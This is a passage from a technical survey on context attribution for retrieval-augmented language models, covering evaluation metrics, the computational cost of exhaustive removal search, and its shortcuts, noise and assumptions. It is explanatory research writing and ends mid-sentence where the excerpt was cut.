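Precision@k counts shared documents but doesn't measure how much damage removing them does. The table compares four choices at k = 2 in the near-tie from the weather example, where d₃ is worth 11.9 instead of 5.

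| Set chosen | Removal drop | Precision@2 | Share of the optimal drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| {d₁, d₂} | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| {d₁, d₃} | 11.9 | 1/2 | 0.99 |
| {d₃, d₄} | 11.9 | 0 | 0.99 |
| {d₁, d₄} | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Removing {d₃, d₄} produces 99% of the largest possible drop, but a method that picks this pair has a precision of zero. A method that picks {d₁, d₄} has a precision of 1/2, even though removing that pair has no effect. The share of the optimal drop, which is a method's drop divided by the largest possible drop, ranks these choices much more sensibly, scoring them 0.99 and 0. Exhaustive search has already computed every value needed for this score. Nematov and colleagues report only precision for this experiment, so their results don't show how many of the apparent errors were near-ties.

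Dividing by the largest drop also makes scores easier to compare across queries and models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) shows why this matters for comprehensiveness, which averages the drop over a whole ranking. It compares two linear models with four inputs each, both with perfectly accurate attributions. The model that relied mostly on one input scored 0.90, and the one that spread its reliance more evenly scored 0.75. For two real text classifiers on the same data, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one and 0.8 for the other, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second.

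Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score so that the lowest possible value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They find these limits by trying every order of deletion for short inputs, and by beam search for long ones. Many comparisons between models changed after rescaling. The same can be done for removal sets:

rescaled drop = (drop of the chosen set − smallest drop) / (largest drop − smallest drop)

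This also handles negative drops, which would make a simple share hard to interpret. The result is unstable when the largest and smallest drops are close together, but then the choice of documents hardly matters, and reporting the drops themselves would show this.

The average precision of exact Shapley values on Natural Questions also varied by model, from 0.73 for Qwen to 0.78 for Mistral and Llama. Nematov and colleagues link the higher precision to larger models making better use of context. But precision here measures whether two calculations on the same model agree, so a model could use its documents well and still score low if the documents interact strongly or are nearly equal in importance.

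Cohen-Wang and colleagues use another metric, the linear datamodeling score, which tests whether attribution scores predict the effects of many different removals. For each prompt in a random sample with some sources missing, they add up the scores of the remaining sources. They then compute Spearman's rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. A perfect score means the sums rank the sampled prompts in the same order as the probabilities do.

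Over all 16 subsets in the original weather example, this correlation is 0.81 for the Shapley values, (6, 6, 5, 0), and 0.57 for the leave-one-out scores, (0, 0, 5, 0). But at k = 1, only leave-one-out matches the exhaustive search. The Shapley values are therefore better here for predicting what the model would do with an arbitrary selection of documents, and leave-one-out is better for finding the most damaging single removal.

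ContextCite has an advantage on this metric because it trains on the same kind of random ablations that the test uses. Its results are still informative because the test prompts are new. With 32 ablations, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity across three datasets and two models. It did so both on this metric and on the log-probability drop from removing the top one, three or five sentences.

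The linear datamodeling score also needs no exhaustive search, so it works for contexts with hundreds of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users leave a few ablations out of the fit and check the linear model's predictions against them before trusting the attribution scores for a particular answer. They expect the model to be least reliable when many sources contain the same information.

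## How the cost grows with the number of documents

Exhaustive search is practical for ten documents, but for fifty it is practical only if k is very small. Some shortcuts reduce the computation without changing the result, while others only approximate it. Repeated documents cause problems for several of these shortcuts.

### Counting evaluations

With n documents, leave-one-out takes n + 1 evaluations, one with each document removed and one with the full prompt. Exhaustively removing every set of k documents takes C(n, k) + 1, where C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) is the number of possible sets. Exact Shapley values take 2ⁿ, one for each subset of the documents.

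| Documents (n) | Single removals | Pairs (k = 2) | Sets of five (k = 5) | All subsets (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 252 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 15,504 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 2,118,760 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

At one evaluation per second, evaluating all 252 sets of five from ten documents takes about four minutes. The same search takes over four hours for 20 documents and about 25 days for 50. Evaluating all subsets takes 17 minutes for ten documents, 12 days for 20 and about 36 million years for 50. Evaluations can run in parallel because none depends on another's result, but this does not help much when evaluating all subsets of 50 documents.

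Finding the most damaging pair among ten documents takes 46 evaluations, fewer than the 64 that Nematov and colleagues allowed their approximate methods in the middle setting. Someone who only wants that pair therefore has little reason to approximate. Searching every k from 2 to 5 takes 628 evaluations, but Nematov and colleagues could instead reuse the 1,024 utilities they had computed for exact Shapley values.

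An evaluation also takes less computation when the response is fixed, because the model can score all the response's tokens in one pass, whereas writing a new answer takes one pass per token. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) value product reviews by how much each one improves an AI-written summary, so every nonempty subset of reviews requires writing and grading a new summary. With eight reviews, that is 255 summaries per query.

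### Counting tokens

The model also has to process the remaining documents in each evaluation. The 45 prompts with a pair removed contain eight documents each, so the search covers 370 documents in all, including the ten in the full prompt. The approximation uses 64 random prompts that contain half the documents on average, or about 320 documents in all. At 200 tokens per document, the search uses 74,000 tokens and the approximation about 64,000, so the search takes fewer evaluations but slightly more text.

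Removing more documents leaves shorter prompts. There are 45 ways to remove either two or eight documents from ten, but the prompts left after removing eight contain only 90 documents in total, compared with 360 after removing two. Testing the removal of every set of five from 50 documents would mean processing about 95 million documents, or 19 billion tokens at 200 tokens per document, to explain one answer.

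### Reusing the start of a prompt

Much of this reading is repetition. A typical language model computes keys and values for each token in a prompt, which later tokens use through attention. These depend only on the text up to that point, so if two prompts begin with the same documents, a program can save the keys and values for that part and reuse them. This is called prefix caching or KV caching.

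In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) compute leave-one-out scores by reusing the model's computation for the documents before the removed one. After document i is removed, the first i − 1 documents are unchanged, so the model processes only the n − i that follow. This halves the number of documents processed over all removals, from n(n − 1) to n(n − 1)/2. The measured speedup was about 1.6 times. In theory, the scores should be identical to those computed without reuse, and in practice they differed only by small rounding errors.

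The saving is larger for exhaustive search because more prompts share a beginning. Of the 45 prompts with a pair removed from ten documents, 28 begin with d₁ and d₂. When k of n documents are removed in every possible way, a program that processes each distinct beginning once handles C(n + 1, k + 1) − 1 documents, compared with C(n, k) × (n − k) without caching. The table gives the totals for ten documents, including the full prompt.

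| Reference | Documents processed | With prefix caching |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 55 |
| Pairs | 370 | 166 |
| Sets of five | 1,270 | 466 |
| All subsets | 5,120 | 1,023 |

For large n, the saving approaches a factor of k + 1. For sets of five from 50 documents, it is 5.3, which still leaves 18 million documents to process. These figures exclude the question and the response. If the question follows the documents, the model has to process the question and response again for every prompt, so caching helps less when the documents are short or the response is long.

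Some models allow more reuse. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) estimated Shapley values for a Fusion-in-Decoder model, which encodes each document separately before combining them, so a program can encode each document once and use the result in any subset. Together with decoding in batches of 100, this reuse cut the time for a document-level explanation from 5.25 minutes to 8.5 seconds.

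They also made generating new answers faster. For many subsets, the model gives an answer it has already given for another subset, so their program proposes the earlier answers and checks them in one pass. This reduced the time from 5.25 minutes to 1.41. A similar technique could help RAGE, which generates an answer for every set it tests, but the technique doesn't help when the response is fixed.

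### Pruning for yes-or-no conditions

A search can skip some subsets if it only tests whether the answer meets a yes-or-no condition. Rorseth and colleagues do this in their work on if-then rules, where the user supplies the condition, such as the answer being correct or containing a certain phrase. A retention rule holds if the answer meets the condition whenever the prompt includes every document in a set, and an omission rule holds if the answer meets it whenever the prompt leaves out every document in the set.

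A set is a valid retention rule only if it and every larger set that contains it meet the condition. The search therefore starts with all n documents and works down through sets of n − 1, n − 2, and so on. When a set fails, none of its subsets can be a rule, so the program skips them. The search for omission rules works the same way, but starts from an empty prompt and adds documents. The idea comes from Apriori, an algorithm for finding items that often occur together in data.

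Suppose again that someone asks whether it is sunny in Suvsambil, and the model answers "Yes" if the prompt includes d₁ or d₂. To find retention rules for "Yes", the program tests all four documents, the four sets of three and the six pairs. Only {d₃, d₄} fails. The program then skips d₃ alone, d₄ alone and the empty prompt, and finds that d₁ or d₂ alone is enough. This takes 13 model runs instead of 16. Finding omission rules for any answer other than "Yes" takes only six runs, because keeping d₁ or d₂ alone already fails. The smallest omission rule is {d₁, d₂}.

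Rorseth and colleagues measured the saving on 50 HotpotQA questions, which GPT-5 mini answered from up to ten sources, two of them necessary. The retention condition was a correct answer, and the omission condition was an incorrect answer. With ten sources, finding all the omission rules took about 250 calls and finding all the retention rules took about 500, compared with 1,024 for testing every subset. Searching for both kinds of rule at once took about 750 calls, which was no saving over running the two searches separately.

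They expected the search for retention rules to test fewer subsets than the search for omission rules. In a simulation where the model needed both necessary sources, only a quarter of all subsets included both, so the search for retention rules could skip about three quarters of the subsets, while the search for omission rules could skip only about a quarter. The order reversed with GPT-5 mini because it often answered correctly without having both sources. Sometimes it guessed, and sometimes another source made up for a missing one. For a question about whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, for example, a source that gave an early release date for a Beastie Boys song could replace the one that gave the year the band formed.

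This pruning loses no rules, but it does not work for finding the largest drop in likelihood, because a small drop for one set does not limit the drop for larger sets. In the original weather example, removing d₁ or d₂ alone causes no drop, so a search that discarded them would miss the drop of 12 from removing both. The search also cannot skip sets by using a large set's drop as an upper limit for every set inside it. That limit would hold if documents never lowered the utility, but some removal drops are negative.

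One could turn the likelihood into a yes-or-no condition, such as whether it drops by at least 10. A search for omission rules would then find {d₁, d₂}. However, a rule must hold no matter what else is missing, so the search would reject a pair whose removal causes a drop of 11 if also removing a third document reduced the drop to 9.

Even with pruning, the number of calls grows exponentially, and Rorseth and colleagues treat ten sources as the practical limit. For larger sets, they suggest grouping the documents. In their illustration, a safety researcher has 50 documents with hidden instructions and wants to know which combinations make a model output a forbidden string. The program merges the documents into a few groups, finds which groups affect the output, discards the others and splits those it kept. It identifies the two responsible documents in at most 78 calls, although there are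 1,225 possible pairs. This works because so few documents affect the output and the two responsible have their effect regardless of what else is in the prompt.

### AttriBoT's approximations

AttriBoT adds three approximations to prefix caching, all aimed at leave-one-out scores for long contexts.

The first way to reduce the computation is to use a smaller proxy model, usually from the same family. The large model writes the response, and the small one measures how much less probable that response becomes without each source. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, leave-one-out scores for HotpotQA sentences correlated at 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and at 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smallest proxy needs about 1/70 as much. Proxies from a different family worked less well.

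The small model can also be used as a filter, so that the large model rescores only the sources the small model ranks highest. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those that mattered most for the large model.

AttriBoT also removes text in groups. It scores whole paragraphs first, keeps the few whose removal causes the largest drops, and then scores the sentences in those paragraphs within the shortened context. With 40 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, ordinary leave-one-out processes 40 × 39 = 1,560 sentences. Removing each paragraph in turn requires processing 10 × 36 = 360 sentences, and scoring the eight sentences in the top two paragraphs adds 8 × 7 = 56. The total is 416, almost four times fewer.

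Liu and colleagues tested these shortcuts against exact leave-one-out scores from the large model on about 3,000 questions from three datasets, with an average of 38 to 50 sources per question. They used a statistical test to find sources with unusually high exact scores, then measured how highly each faster method ranked them. Combining the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster, so that it ran about 30 times faster than writing the response. The scores still agreed with exact leave-one-out better than scores from earlier methods.

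ContextCite needed much more computation than AttriBoT to reach the same agreement with leave-one-out scores. But ContextCite is not designed to estimate those scores, so the test does not show that AttriBoT is better at finding which documents an answer depends on.

### Groups that contain duplicates

Grouping assumes that the drop from removing a whole group is close to the sum of its members' separate drops. In HotpotQA, these two quantities had a correlation of 0.97 across paragraphs. But most paragraphs have little effect on the answer, and two sentences in the same paragraph rarely state the same fact, so the correlation could be high even if the errors were large in the few groups that contain repetition.

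If d₁ and d₂ are in the same group, removing the group causes a drop of 12, but removing either report alone causes no drop. AttriBoT would correctly keep this group, then remove each report alone and give both a score of zero. These scores match exact leave-one-out, so the test described above would count them as a success.

The result changes if the duplicates are in different groups. Suppose d₁ is grouped with d₃, and d₂ with d₄. Removing the first group causes a drop of 5 and removing the second causes none, so AttriBoT keeps only d₁ and d₃. With d₂ gone, removing d₁ causes a drop of 12, so d₁ gets a final score of 12, although its exact leave-one-out score is 0. This is a large error by AttriBoT's standard, but it reveals that the answer depends on the fact in d₁.

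Liu and colleagues strongly recommend deleting duplicates before computing leave-one-out scores. This helps find which facts an answer relies on. But the scores then apply to a prompt the model never received, and we can't say anything about d₂ if it was deleted in advance.

The same problem affects a later use of AttriBoT. Trinh and colleagues calculate each passage's share by dividing its positive drop by the sum of all positive drops. If the share is at least as large as an equal split, they count the passage as a source of the answer. Otherwise, they infer that the model mainly used its own knowledge. In the weather example, the shares are (0, 0, 1, 0), so this rule would imply that the model already knew it was sunny in the fictional country of Suvsambil.

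### Later ways to save evaluations

Other methods avoid removing documents when they score a new answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* trains a weight for each attention head by removing random parts of many prompts. Scoring a new answer then needs only the attention from a single pass. On HotpotQA, keeping only the top-ranked passages improved answers more with this method's ranking than with ContextCite's ranking from 32 ablations.

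The method may not transfer well to every model. *Jevidence* (2026) applied it as published to four models with the Gemma architecture, and the method's top-ranked passage was correct only 28% to 43% of the time. *Jevidence* instead trains its attention-based scores to predict leave-one-out results. Scoring then takes little compute, but the scores treat duplicates the same way leave-one-out does.

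Liaw and colleagues estimate all the leave-one-out scores with a number of evaluations that does not depend on the length of the prompt. They give each token a weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (absent), which sets how much they mask attention to it. The log-probability of the response varies smoothly with these weights, so a Taylor series can approximate the effect of removing a token completely. One backward pass gives the first-order term for every token, and derivatives in random directions estimate the higher-order terms. The method also removes the tokens with the largest estimated errors one at a time to get their exact scores.

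For an error of about ε, this requires on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations. They prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, and their experiments on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this assumption. The saving matters for prompts with thousands of tokens, but with ten documents, exact leave-one-out needs only 11 evaluations.

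Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the number of subsets by grouping documents with similar text. Their method, Cluster Shapley, computes exact Shapley values for m groups, which takes about 2ᵐ evaluations, and splits each group's value equally among its members. In the weather example, grouping d₁ with d₂ reduces the 16 subsets to eight and still gives the exact values, (6, 6, 5, 0). On Amazon reviews, Cluster Shapley reached a given accuracy with far fewer evaluations than Kernel SHAP or random orders. It makes errors when similar documents contribute different amounts. The user can reduce these errors by requiring a closer match within each group, but this takes more evaluations.

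Randl and colleagues limit the evaluations to ten per document, or 2ⁿ if that is smaller. Their calculation therefore covers every subset for up to five documents and a sample for more. To get closer to exact Shapley values, they fit Kernel SHAP to many random selections of the same evaluations and average the results, which requires no further model calls. They still consider the computation required a possible obstacle to monitoring large systems in real time. MaxShapley avoids removals altogether, as described earlier, but it no longer measures influence.

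### Greedy removal

Greedy removal searches for large sets without trying them all. It tests n documents in the first round, n − 1 in the second, and so on for k rounds. For sets of five from 50 documents, this takes 240 removals instead of 2.1 million.

Greedy removal takes less computation than exhaustive removal, but it can miss the best set of documents. In the weather example at k = 2, it reaches a drop of only 5, while removing the best pair gives a drop of 12.

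Greedy methods often come with a guarantee, which depends on diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the removal drop of S. The function f is submodular if, for any sets A ⊆ B and any document i outside B:

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

Suppose removals have diminishing returns, meaning that removing a document does less additional damage when more documents are already gone, and suppose no removal raises the utility. If greedy removal has taken out the set A so far, also removing the k documents in the best set would close the whole gap between the drop f(A) and the largest possible drop. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those k documents would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each round leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k rounds, the drop is at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the largest possible, which is 75% at k = 2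 and never below 63%.

The drop of 5 is only 42% of 12, so the condition must fail here. Removing d₁ first adds nothing to the drop, but removing it after d₂ adds 12. Redundant documents give removal increasing returns, because the drop occurs only when the last copy is removed. Greedy removal is then not guaranteed to reach any minimum percentage of the largest drop. If removing the temperature in d₃ caused a drop of 0.12 instead of 5, greedy removal would still take d₃ first and reach 1% of the largest drop.

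When documents are redundant, a second copy adds less than the first, so the guarantee applies to greedily choosing documents to keep rather than to remove. In the weather example, this picks d₁ or d₂ and then d₃, which is the best pair to keep. With e₁ and e₂, which work only together, greedy removal finds the largest drop, 17. Greedy keeping starts with e₃ for a gain of 5 and then stops because neither e₁ nor e₂ adds anything alone, although keeping e₁ and e₂ would gain 12. Retrieved documents can include both kinds of pair, and then neither guarantee holds.

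A different greedy search finds the duplicates by starting with an empty prompt and repeatedly adding the document that raises the utility least, until only k documents are left out. In the weather example, it adds d₄ and then d₃, leaving out {d₁, d₂}, the optimal removal set at k = 2. At k = 1, it must also add one of the weather reports. Leaving out only the other gives a drop of 0, while ordinary greedy removal finds the best drop, 5.

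Running both searches and keeping the larger drop takes 1,500 evaluations for sets of five from 50 documents, plus one for the full prompt. For pairs from ten documents it takes 71, more than the 45 needed to test every pair. The larger drop is a lower bound on the maximum. If removing an attribution method's top k documents causes a smaller drop than this bound, the method has missed a more damaging set, but matching or exceeding the bound doesn't show that it found the most damaging one.

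## What the reference assumes about scores and removals

Exhaustive search always finds the set of documents whose removal causes the largest measured drop in score. However, the measurement is somewhat noisy and may reflect an answer's wording more than its meaning, and deleting a document changes more about the prompt than the information it contains.

### One wording of the answer

Suppose one document says that it is sunny in Suvsambil and another says that the sun is shining there. With both in the prompt, the model writes "It is sunny" with probability 0.6 and "The sun is shining" with probability 0.3. It writes the first, which becomes the target response. Removing the first document swaps the two probabilities. The removal drop is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.3, although the total probability of the two answers is still 0.9 and both mean the same thing.

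Suppose that removing another document lowers the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.2. The probability of reporting sunshine falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but the removal drop is only 0.41. At k = 1, the search would return the document that affected only the wording.

Long answers cause a different problem because the score sums the log-probabilities of all tokens. For example, a single token in a 200-token answer might state the fact. If removing document A lowers that token's probability from 0.80 to 0.02, the score drops by 3.69. If removing document B makes each of the other 199 tokens about 2% less probable, the score drops by roughly 4, so the search ranks B above A. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the average log-likelihood per token instead of the sum. This makes drops comparable between answers of different lengths, but B still ranks above A because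 both drops are divided by 200. Restricting the sum to the tokens of one statement helps, but someone has to choose the statement.

Trinh and colleagues prefer to score attribution by whether the model answers correctly. They gave models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with the full context, with no context, with the context minus the k passages an attribution method ranked highest, and with only those k passages. Their score is high if removing the top passages loses most of the accuracy the context added and keeping only those passages recovers most of it. The table compares this score with the drop in log-probability on HotpotQA, both at k = 1. The TracLLM method combines a guided search with leave-one-out scores.

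| Method | Correctness score, Llama 3 8B | Log-probability drop, Llama 3 8B | Correctness score, Qwen3 32B | Log-probability drop, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 22.3 | 0.46 | 25.8 |
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 41.7 | 0.20 | 26.5 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 23.3 | 0.20 | 27.0 |

TracLLM ranks first of the three by correctness and last by log-probability for both models. Trinh and colleagues argue that likelihood metrics favour methods built on the same kind of removal. That seems plausible, but the two scores come from different datasets, so the table doesn't show how much of the disagreement is due to the metric. Correctness is also the wrong test when the original answer was false, since removing the document that misled the model would improve the score. For attribution, the test should be whether the new answer matches the model's original answer, right or wrong.

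### Regenerating and judging the answer

Computing a removal drop requires the probability of a chosen text under a changed prompt, which closed models may not expose. Patel and colleagues and Saha Roy and colleagues both cite avoiding this requirement as an advantage of methods that need only the model's text. Saha Roy and colleagues' system, RAGONITE, represents each answer as a vector and measures how similar the answers generated after removals are to the original. It runs the removals in parallel and takes about two seconds to explain an answer.

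Vector similarity depends on more than meaning. Nematov and colleagues compared their models' answers with the correct ones and found similarities of 0.87 to 0.88 on BioASQ but only 0.38 to 0.42 on Natural Questions. The gap in accuracy was much smaller when an AI judge graded the answers. They suspect the Natural Questions similarities are low because the correct answers are often only one or a few words long. Similarities can also be too close together to be useful. Saha Roy and colleagues describe a case where the top group of passages would get 20% of the credit and each of five others about 16%. They rescale the shares to favour the top group, which makes the result easier to read but adds no information about which group mattered.

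A language model can judge meaning more directly, but its grades may depend on phrasing. In FullShapley, the reference that Patel and colleagues used for MaxShapley, a model grades each new answer from 0 to 1. In one example, two answers both identified Connie May Fowler as a memoirist and cited the same two memoirs. The answer generated from four relevant sources scored 0.3, while the answer generated with an irrelevant source added scored 1.0. If these grades were accurate, the irrelevant source would have a removal drop of 0.7. Each answer received the same grade in all ten runs, so averaging more runs would not have corrected the error. Patel and colleagues present only this pair, so it is unclear how often such large differences occur.

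Judges do better on a narrower task. In their work on if-then rules, Rorseth and colleagues asked a model only whether an answer was equivalent to the correct one. An expert reviewed 100 of these judgments, each covering ten sampled answers, and found 98.89% precision and 100% recall. For example, the judge accepted "NBA Development League" for "NBA G League", which string matching would have rejected. These were short factual answers, and paragraphs would be harder to compare.

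The same yes-or-no test could compare each new answer with the original. The share of new answers that keep the original meaning estimates the total probability of that meaning, which was 0.9 in the sunshine example. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.16 for ten new answers and a true share of 0.5. A reasonable compromise is to search with likelihoods where they are available, then generate a few answers without the winning set to check that the meaning changes.

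### Noise in the likelihoods

The score of a fixed response can vary between runs, even though scoring involves no random sampling. A graphics processor (GPU) rounds as it adds numbers, so the total depends on the order of addition, and that order can change with the other prompts the GPU is processing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside others and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was similar across four models and four types of GPU, and the variation grew with the number of prompts in a batch.

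Log-probabilities can vary substantially even when probabilities near 0 are stable. Fu and colleagues found that the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. If a token's logit changes by a small amount δ and the others stay the same, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ, while the logarithm of p changes by about (1 − p)δ. At p = 0.02, the changes are about 0.02δ and 0.98δ. The log-probability is therefore most sensitive for tokens that a removal has made improbable, and those tokens often determine the result of the search.

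Differences in hardware and number format can also change generated answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, in 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs differed, but 32-bit arithmetic reduced the differences considerably. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that switching between two 16-bit formats changed the output even on identical hardware. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), specialised code can make repeated outputs identical, but this has drawbacks.

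Running every removal on one machine with the same settings makes the search more repeatable. Rounding errors remain, so the search might still return a different set on another machine when the two best sets are nearly tied.

### Why the winning drop tends to be too high

Suppose each measured v(D \ S) has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The search picks the lowest value, so it favours sets whose errors lower the measured value. On average, the chosen set's measured drop from v(D) is therefore larger than its true drop. An error in v(D) shifts every drop equally, so it does not affect the choice.

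For normally distributed errors and M candidate sets, the average excess is at most σ√(2 ln M). To see why, let X be the largest of the M errors. For any t > 0:

e^(t × E[X]) ≤ E[e^(tX)] ≤ M × e^(t²σ²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upward. The second holds because e^(tX) is one of M positive terms, each with an expected value of e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

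E[X] ≤ (ln M)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln M)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln M). The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error, so the same bound applies to it. The bound holds even if the errors are not independent.

The bound is about 2.8σ for the 45 pairs from ten documents and about 3.3σ for the 252 sets of five. If no document affected the answer and the errors were independent, the largest of the 252 drops would still average about 2.8σ. The excess is much smaller when one set is far ahead of the rest, because errors then rarely change which set is chosen.

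With σ = 0.1, an excess of 0.33 is small compared with a drop of 12, but the noise can still change which set ranks first. If the best two sets have true drops of 12 and 11.9 and their errors are independent, the search puts them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Averaging ten independent runs takes 2,520 evaluations instead of 252, but it divides σ by √10, which reduces the bound for 252 sets to about 1.05σ and the rate of wrong orderings to about 1%.

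Held-out re-scoring takes far fewer runs. After the search picks a set of documents, re-scoring measures that set again in new runs that the search did not use. The new average is an unbiased estimate of the drop in score from removing that set, but if noise led the search to pick the wrong set, re-scoring does not correct the choice.

To improve the choice as well, one can keep the ten best sets from the first pass, score each ten more times, and choose the winner from the new scores. Ten further runs then measure the winner's drop. This takes 362 evaluations, not counting repeats of the full prompt. It can still miss the best set if noise in the first pass kept that set out of the top ten.

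Separate runs also make comparisons between methods fairer. If exact Shapley values and the optimal removal set come from the same 1,024 measured utilities, they share measurement errors, which can make them agree more than they would if they came from separate runs.

### Repeated answers from commercial models

Rorseth and colleagues tested whether repeated sampling changed the rules they found. They used 50 HotpotQA questions, each with two necessary sources and three distractors. For every combination of sources, they sampled up to ten answers from GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. A combination passed if at least half of its answers matched the correct one. They then compared the rules they found with those they would expect if a model needed both necessary sources to answer correctly.

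The omission rules for wrong answers had about 100% precision but much lower recall. The retention rules for correct answers had nearly perfect recall but much lower precision. Gemini generally did best, followed by Claude and then GPT-5 Mini. Using a majority of ten answers instead of a single answer made almost no difference for any of them.

Random variation between answers was therefore not the main reason the rules differed from those expected. As in the pruning tests, the models often answered correctly without both necessary sources. Some of the expected rules were also wrong. For example, HotpotQA accepts only "film director" as the profession shared by Boris Barnet and Baltasar Kormákur, although the two necessary sources also support "actor".

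The result is encouraging for searches that test short answers with a yes-or-no condition. It does not show that the searches found the same rules each time, because precision and recall can stay constant while the rules change. It also provides little evidence about near-ties between likelihoods, where a much smaller error can change which one is highest.

### Deletion, replacement and shuffling

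Deleting a document removes its information, but it also shortens the prompt and moves every later document forward. A removal drop includes the effects of all these changes.

Input length can affect performance by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Mistral with up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text and masked that text so the models could not attend to it. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% at the longest length, and the paper attributes this loss to length.

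*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this reading. At 32,000 tokens, masking irrelevant filler lowered the log-likelihood by 1.20 and accuracy by 46 percentage points on a retrieval task, while leaving the same filler visible lowered neither. Masking leaves long gaps between the positions of the visible tokens, and the model never encountered such gaps in training. The type of visible filler also affects accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of questions correctly without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with the same text masked, and 36.0% with blank space.

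The blank space had no such effect at about 2,000 tokens, the length of ten 200-token documents. Changes in length are therefore probably a minor problem for short retrieved passages, but they could matter for a search over long documents.

Replacing a document with neutral text of the same length keeps the other documents in place, but it requires deciding what counts as neutral. For inputs in general, *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes using a fixed substitute, drawing one at random from a background collection, or drawing one that fits the remaining inputs. For retrieved documents, a substitute that fits the rest might repeat the fact that was removed. A random document usually avoids this, and averaging over several reduces the influence of any one.

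The changed prompt may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, in which case a low likelihood could reflect the unfamiliar prompt rather than the missing information. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) measured this problem in text classifiers by how much accuracy they lost when parts of the input were missing. Training the classifiers on such inputs made them much more robust, however the parts were removed, and the paper recommends doing this before computing explanations. Retraining is less suitable here because it produces a different model, and the search would then explain how the new model scores an answer that the old one wrote.

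*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) keeps the model unchanged and uses another model to rewrite the text. Its tests for unusual inputs classed the rewritten text as normal, even for models without task-specific training. In RAG, a rewrite could keep a document's style and length but drop the relevant fact. Contradicting the fact, such as by changing "sunny" to "cloudy", would be a different experiment, because contradictory evidence can lower the likelihood more than missing evidence does.

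Deleting whole documents is probably less disruptive than deleting words, since a prompt with eight passages looks much like one with ten. Prompts with very few documents are more unusual. Rorseth and colleagues did not run their models on an empty set of sources, and recorded the answer as "N/A". Exact Shapley values depend on prompts with few or no documents, but a search that removes up to five of ten documents always leaves at least five.

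### The effect of position

The order of documents can affect both answers and scores. Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley with Claude Haiku 3.5 on 30 MuSiQue questions that each had exactly two relevant sources. Agreement with the human labels was 0.12 higher on the Jaccard index when the relevant sources came first than when all sources were in random order. In their main tests, they shuffled the sources before each model call so that no source would benefit from its position. The 0.12 difference reflects how the model scored sources, so it does not measure how much position changes a removal drop.

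Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that passage position had only a marginal effect on answers in realistic conditions. Retrieval systems tend to rank misleading passages highly as well as relevant ones, so a favourable position helps both kinds. Over 60% of queries had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten. Arranging passages to suit a model's preferences worked no better than shuffling them.

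This is reassuring for average accuracy, but the reference concerns individual answers. In the RAGE demonstration about tennis players, moving one document from first place to second changed the answer. Such changes can cancel out in average accuracy and still affect which documents a search returns for a single query.

One can average each utility over several random document orders, using the same orders for every candidate set so that the choice of orders affects them all similarly. With ten orders, finding the best pair from ten documents takes 460 evaluations instead of 46. The result then applies to a typical order, which may differ from the order that produced the answer.

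| Change to the prompt | What stays the same | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Order of the remaining documents | Length and positions change along with the information |
| Replace it with neutral text | Length and positions | The new text may affect the answer |
| Mask attention to it | Positions | The model may handle the gap badly |
| Delete it and average over shuffled orders | No particular order | The result no longer describes the original prompt |

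Deletion is the natural way to test what the model would do with a shorter list of documents. Replacement better isolates the effect of the information in a document. If both return the same optimal set, length and position probably did not determine the result.

### The fixed retrieval set

The search assumes that nothing replaces a removed document. In a real system, when a document is deleted from the collection, the next one in the ranking enters the prompt. Suppose the system retrieves ten documents, two of which report sunshine, and a third such report ranks eleventh. Removing the two reports from the prompt causes a drop of 12. If they are deleted from the collection instead, the third report enters the prompt and the drop may be close to zero.

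To measure the effect of deletion from the collection, one can fill the gaps before scoring:

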